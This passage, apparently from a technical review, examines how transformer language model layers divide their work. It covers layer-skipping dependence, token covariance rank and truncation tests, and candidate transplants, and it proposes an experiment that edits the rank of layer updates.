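| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text | Classifiers trained on the states improve, while the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
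| Prediction ensembling | Combine many neurons' votes for likely tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway through and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens are most common in the last layers, and MLP outputs are longest there |

Deleting and swapping layers only distinguishes the layers at the two ends from those in the middle. The boundary between the second and third stages is based on correlational evidence from neuron counts and lens readings. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and note that individual tokens may follow different paths. The name of the last stage is also questionable, because entropy sometimes rises in the final layers of Pythia. Curth and colleagues later saw a similar rise in other models.

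### Which later layers depend on a skipped one?

Csordás and colleagues tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They ran a prompt normally and then again with layer $s$ skipped, so that the state passed through that layer unchanged. If $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is the update of a later layer $\ell$ in the second run, the effect of the skip is

$$\text{effect}(s, \ell) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert}$$

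An effect of 0 means layer $\ell$ wrote the same vector as before, and an effect of 1 means its update changed by as much as its own length. The team took the largest effect across token positions so that rarely used connections would show up. Most of the experiments used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the same ten problems as the team's measurements of update length.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them. Yet the layers in the second half mattered about as much for the model's output as those in the first half. They seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

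In a second version, the team skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect there, apart from a few layers at the very top. The team also replaced the state of one token at a time with an average state. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, replacing any token's state mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. Most transfer of information between positions therefore appears to happen in the first half.

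These results divide the network near its midpoint, where the cosine between update and state also changes sign. This point lies inside the middle phase that Lombardo and colleagues describe, so the results don't support a single role for that phase.

The weak influence of late layers also depends on how a model combines its updates. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters in ten designs. It measured the same effect in 32-layer versions, for skipped layers in the last three-quarters of the network. In the usual design, which adds every update to a single stream, about 1% of layer pairs had an effect above 0.45. The share was 7% with hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams, and 16% with attention residuals, where each layer takes a learned mixture of all earlier outputs.

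Swapping layers gave a similar result. The loss changed by more than 15% for 8% of pairs in the usual design, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with attention residuals. A late position alone therefore does not make layers weakly connected. The pattern also appears in most of the protein models studied in *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), with ESM3 as the clearest exception.

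### Token covariance maps

Eliasof combined measurements of within-prompt rank with interventions on the states. The study covers 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families and 12 benchmarks in which a model chooses among listed answers. Its main tool is the token covariance map. If $\tilde H$ is the matrix of states at one layer, with one row for each of the prompt's $T$ tokens and the mean row subtracted, the map is

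$$C = \frac{1}{d}\,\tilde H \tilde H^\top$$

Each entry of the $T \times T$ matrix $C$ shows how closely the states at two token positions vary together, so one can pick out the block that links two answer options, or the question and one option. The eigenvalues of $C$ are the squared singular values of $\tilde H$ divided by $d$, so the effective rank of $C$ is the squared effective rank of the centred states.

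The rank was lowest between the first and last layers sampled in 99.97% of the 19,880 combinations of model and prompt. In Pythia 410M, the rank was nearly the same across layers before training. The dip appeared and deepened during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Eliasof interprets the fall in rank as the model compressing the prompt and the later rise as the model comparing the answers. The timing is consistent with this order. Among the nine depths studied in Qwen2.5-7B, the rank was lowest at the output of layer 4 of 28 (relative depth 0.11), while answers read from intermediate states were most accurate at the output of layer 21 (0.74). This doesn't show that the minimum contributes to the model's preference for the right answer.

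Tests with different instructions weaken the case that the dip in rank is tied to choosing an answer. Three models received the same questions and options, once with an instruction to choose and once with a neutral instruction to inspect the text. The low-rank layers were almost the same under both instructions (an overlap of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and the later changes in the map did not clearly differ. When placeholders replaced the options, the dip remained but the later links between options weakened. So the later structure reflects the presence of candidate answers, but the dip appears whether or not the model has to choose.

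### Truncating the states

To test whether the low-rank region matters, Eliasof kept only the strongest directions of the token covariance map and let the rest of the network run. This replaced the states $H$ with $PH$, where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. The tests used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks, with 200 prompts for each combination.

Keeping a quarter of the directions at the minimum lowered answer accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the cross/self ratio at the last layer by 0.12. Eliasof uses this ratio, the average absolute covariance between different answer options divided by the average within a single option, as a measure of comparison.

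The table compares this damage with the damage from controls of equal size, averaged over the minimum and the layers three before and three after it. Positive numbers mean truncation lowered the cross/self ratio more than the control did.

| Control of equal size | Keeping 25% of directions | Keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto random directions | 0.077 | 0.087 |
| Projection onto random token positions | 0.091 | 0.113 |
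| Gaussian noise | −0.018 | 0.001 |

Truncation did more harm than either of the two random projections, but no more than Gaussian noise. Noise usually adds directions while truncation removes them, so this comparison gives no evidence that lower rank causes the damage. Truncation reduced accuracy more than every control did in only 2 of 12 settings.

If the code follows the published formula, the truncation also deletes the prompt's mean state when it multiplies by $P$. This is because the map's directions come from centred states, so they are all perpendicular to the pattern that gives every token the same weight. Deleting the mean is a drastic change in a model with a massive activation. For example, if the first of 100 tokens has a state of length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the mean has a length of about 10. Subtracting it adds a vector about ten times as long as the original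 state at each of the other 99 positions.

The damage was also spread over several layers. Truncating at the minimum or within three layers of it lowered the ratio by 0.058 more than truncating six layers away. But in a sweep across layers, the largest effect fell within one layer of the minimum in only 1 of 12 settings. Eliasof therefore attributes the effects to a region rather than to any single layer or direction.

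### Transplanting a candidate

A second experiment tested whether the states of a candidate answer affect the model's later preference. Eliasof built pairs of prompts that were identical except that the second replaced one answer option with another of the same token length. Eliasof then copied the replacement's states into the original prompt at a chosen layer, and the model scored the replacement's full text alongside the original options.

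At the minimum, the copied states raised the replacement's score relative to the best original option by 3.7 units of log probability per token. The replacement became the top choice in 9.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 18.1%). In 70 of 72 comparisons, the confidence interval for the difference between the transplant and its control was entirely above zero. The effect extended well past the minimum.

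This is good evidence that the model uses the states at a candidate's positions after that depth. But the advantage over the controls was only 0.5 to 0.6 for patches of equal size at other positions, compared with 3.5 for the states of an unrelated candidate and 3.7 for Gaussian noise. Much of the gain may come from having the replacement's content anywhere in the prompt, which could make that text easier to copy. The experiment also changes what the states contain and doesn't test whether their rank matters.

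### Does the early minimum come from massive activations?

The timing suggests that it could. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 write the massive activation, and of the layers measured, layer 4 has the lowest rank at its output. The nearest other layers measured are 1 and 8, so the true minimum could be a few layers away. Yang and Song found that attention sinks in this model also usually form near layer 4. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest activations in Qwen2.5 jump in early or middle layers and then stay high.

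At the minimum, attention raised the rank and the MLP lowered it in all six combinations of model and benchmark, which also fits this explanation. Shi and colleagues found that the MLP is the main source of massive activations, while the normalisation before it controls their scale. But writing a massive activation from scratch should lower the rank by far more than the 7% drop from the MLP, so if this explanation is right, most of the writing must have happened earlier.

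Eliasof tested the effect of vector length by recomputing the map after scaling every centred state to length 1. An interior minimum still appeared in 91% of cases, and the average rise after it was 15.9, compared with 23.2 before scaling. This doesn't rule out a single long vector as the cause, because subtracting the mean before scaling spreads the massive activation over all the other positions, where rescaling can't remove it.

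In the example with 100 tokens, suppose that all the states are perpendicular.

| Length of the first token's state | Rescaled only | Centred, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 |

The numbers are squared effective ranks. The ordinary tokens point in 99 different directions in every row, but the control could still give a rank of nearly 1.

In another check, seven properties of the prompts and states, including the typical size of the activations, together explained 5% of the variation in the depth of the minimum and 62% of the variation in the size of the later rise. The 5% figure is weak evidence about massive activations, because these appear at nearly the same layer for every prompt.

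Neither control excludes the first token, so the early minimum may only reflect the onset of the massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed a similar dip in Llama 3 8B by preventing the massive activation. Recomputing Eliasof's curves without the first token would be a simple way to test this.

### Predictable updates

Researchers can also test which part of an update matters by removing what a simple model can't predict. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) tried to predict the state after a layer using only the state before it at the same token position.

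For each test state, Yoo found the 64 most similar states in a training set and fitted a linear map that took them to their values after the layer. Applied to the test state $h$, the map $T$ splits the new state into a predictable part and a remainder:

$$h_\ell = T(h_{\ell-1}) + r$$

The updates predicted by the linear map pointed in almost the same direction as the actual updates, while the remainder pointed in quite a different direction. Yoo concludes that most of an update is a routine transformation of the token's own state. The remainder may include information from other tokens, along with anything else the linear map can't fit.

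Yoo then replaced the true state with the prediction, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the output changed. The rank correlation between the prediction error and the change in output was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in two Mamba models, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

Part of this correlation is expected, because the experiment changes the state by exactly the prediction error, and larger changes usually affect the output more. To show that the prediction error is especially important, Yoo would have to compare it with random changes of the same length. The correlation also fell to 0.06 where the linear maps fitted worst, although it rose back to 0.53 with small neural networks. Errors tended to be larger and the correlation weaker in intermediate layers, where the update rank peaks in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2.

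The claim that most of an update is predictable is also less certain than it seems. In one comparison, the linear maps had an average error of 41%, apparently relative to the length of the new state. If the cosine between the predicted and actual updates were 0.99 and the error were perpendicular to the prediction, the error would be only 14% as long as the predicted update. For that error to equal 41% of the new state's length, the predicted update would have to be nearly three times as long as the new state. The 41% error and the 0.99 cosine probably describe different layers or settings.

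Even so, a large update that uses many directions can have little effect. Suppose the last layer adds 10% of the current state at every position, so that $\Delta = 0.1h$. The updates have the same effective rank as the states, perhaps thousands, but the final normalisation cancels the change in length and every token score stays the same. (The tiny constant that normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero makes a negligible difference.)

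### Which roles do the tests support?

The experiments best support the claim that layers in the first half of the network mix information between tokens. Skipping these layers at earlier token positions affects the computation at later positions, while skipping most layers in the second half barely affects it.

The claim that late layers adjust the current prediction also has good support, because these layers matter for the output but have little influence on other computations. This is compatible with Lombardo and colleagues' account, in which late layers write out the selected token. However, late layers could also adjust a prediction by changing confidence or restoring rival candidates, and the skipping experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

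*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a similar split in roles, using simple arithmetic with months, days and clock times. Edits based on the input of a problem had larger effects in earlier layers, and edits based on the output had larger effects in later ones. Changing only the length of the states did little at any depth. This result is expected if each sublayer normalises its input, and it doesn't test whether the length of an update matters.

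The evidence that middle layers sort candidates is mixed. The transplant experiment shows that candidate states influence a later choice, but the answers were already listed in the prompt. The skipping and swapping results also count against a strict sequence in which each layer refines the previous layer's ranking. They fit better with many layers contributing separately to the ranking.

Seeding has the least support from these experiments. The first layer is crucial, but Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, and deleting it deprives every later layer of its normal input, whether or not the first layer introduces candidate next tokens. None of the experiments adds or removes candidate tokens in the early layers on ordinary text.

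### The missing experiment

To test the rank curve directly, researchers would have to change the effective rank of the updates without changing their length. Truncation removes directions, which also shortens the updates. Wang, Ge and colleagues' finding that attention outputs need relatively few directions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

Yang and Song came closest, though they edited states rather than updates. They changed the 32 largest singular values of a prompt's centred states, kept the mean and the directions fixed, and rescaled the result to preserve the total squared length. They made each edit after a layer finished its attention computation, and compared each edit with random changes to the singular values that altered the states by the same amount.

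The edits slightly changed the strength of later attention sinks, by −0.008 in Qwen2.5, −0.015 in GLM-Z1 and +0.056 in GPT-OSS, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. So changing the singular values can affect later computation, but the direction of the effect differs between models. The experiments mainly measured attention to the first token, so they don't show whether such edits affect candidate selection.

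A similar edit could work on updates. Let $v_i$ be the singular directions of a layer's update matrix, $\sigma_i$ their singular values, and $c_i$ the component of one update along $v_i$. The edited update would be

$$\Delta' = \lVert\Delta\rVert\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^{\beta} c_i v_i}{\big\lVert\sum_i \sigma_i^{\beta} c_i v_i\big\rVert}$$

A positive $\beta$ strengthens the directions that are already strong and lowers the effective rank, while a negative $\beta$ makes the directions more equal in strength and raises the rank. For example, if the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, setting $\beta = 1$ squares them and lowers the effective rank from 3.4 to 2.3. Setting $\beta = -1$ makes them equal and raises it to 4. Restoring each update's length would shift these figures somewhat, so researchers should measure the rank again after the edit.

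A suitable control would apply one rotation to all of the layer's updates, chosen to change them as much as the rank edit does. Rotation preserves the updates' lengths and effective rank. Researchers should also reach the same effective rank in several ways, for example by weakening different sets of directions. If these edits had very different effects, the particular directions would matter more than their number.

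The experiment would measure how many plausible tokens remain at each position and at which layer the leading token last changes. If the middle layers need many directions to sort plausible tokens, lowering the rank of their updates should delay or disrupt the choice of token more than rotation does. If the narrowing of late updates helps the model settle on one token, raising the rank of those updates should leave more plausible tokens.
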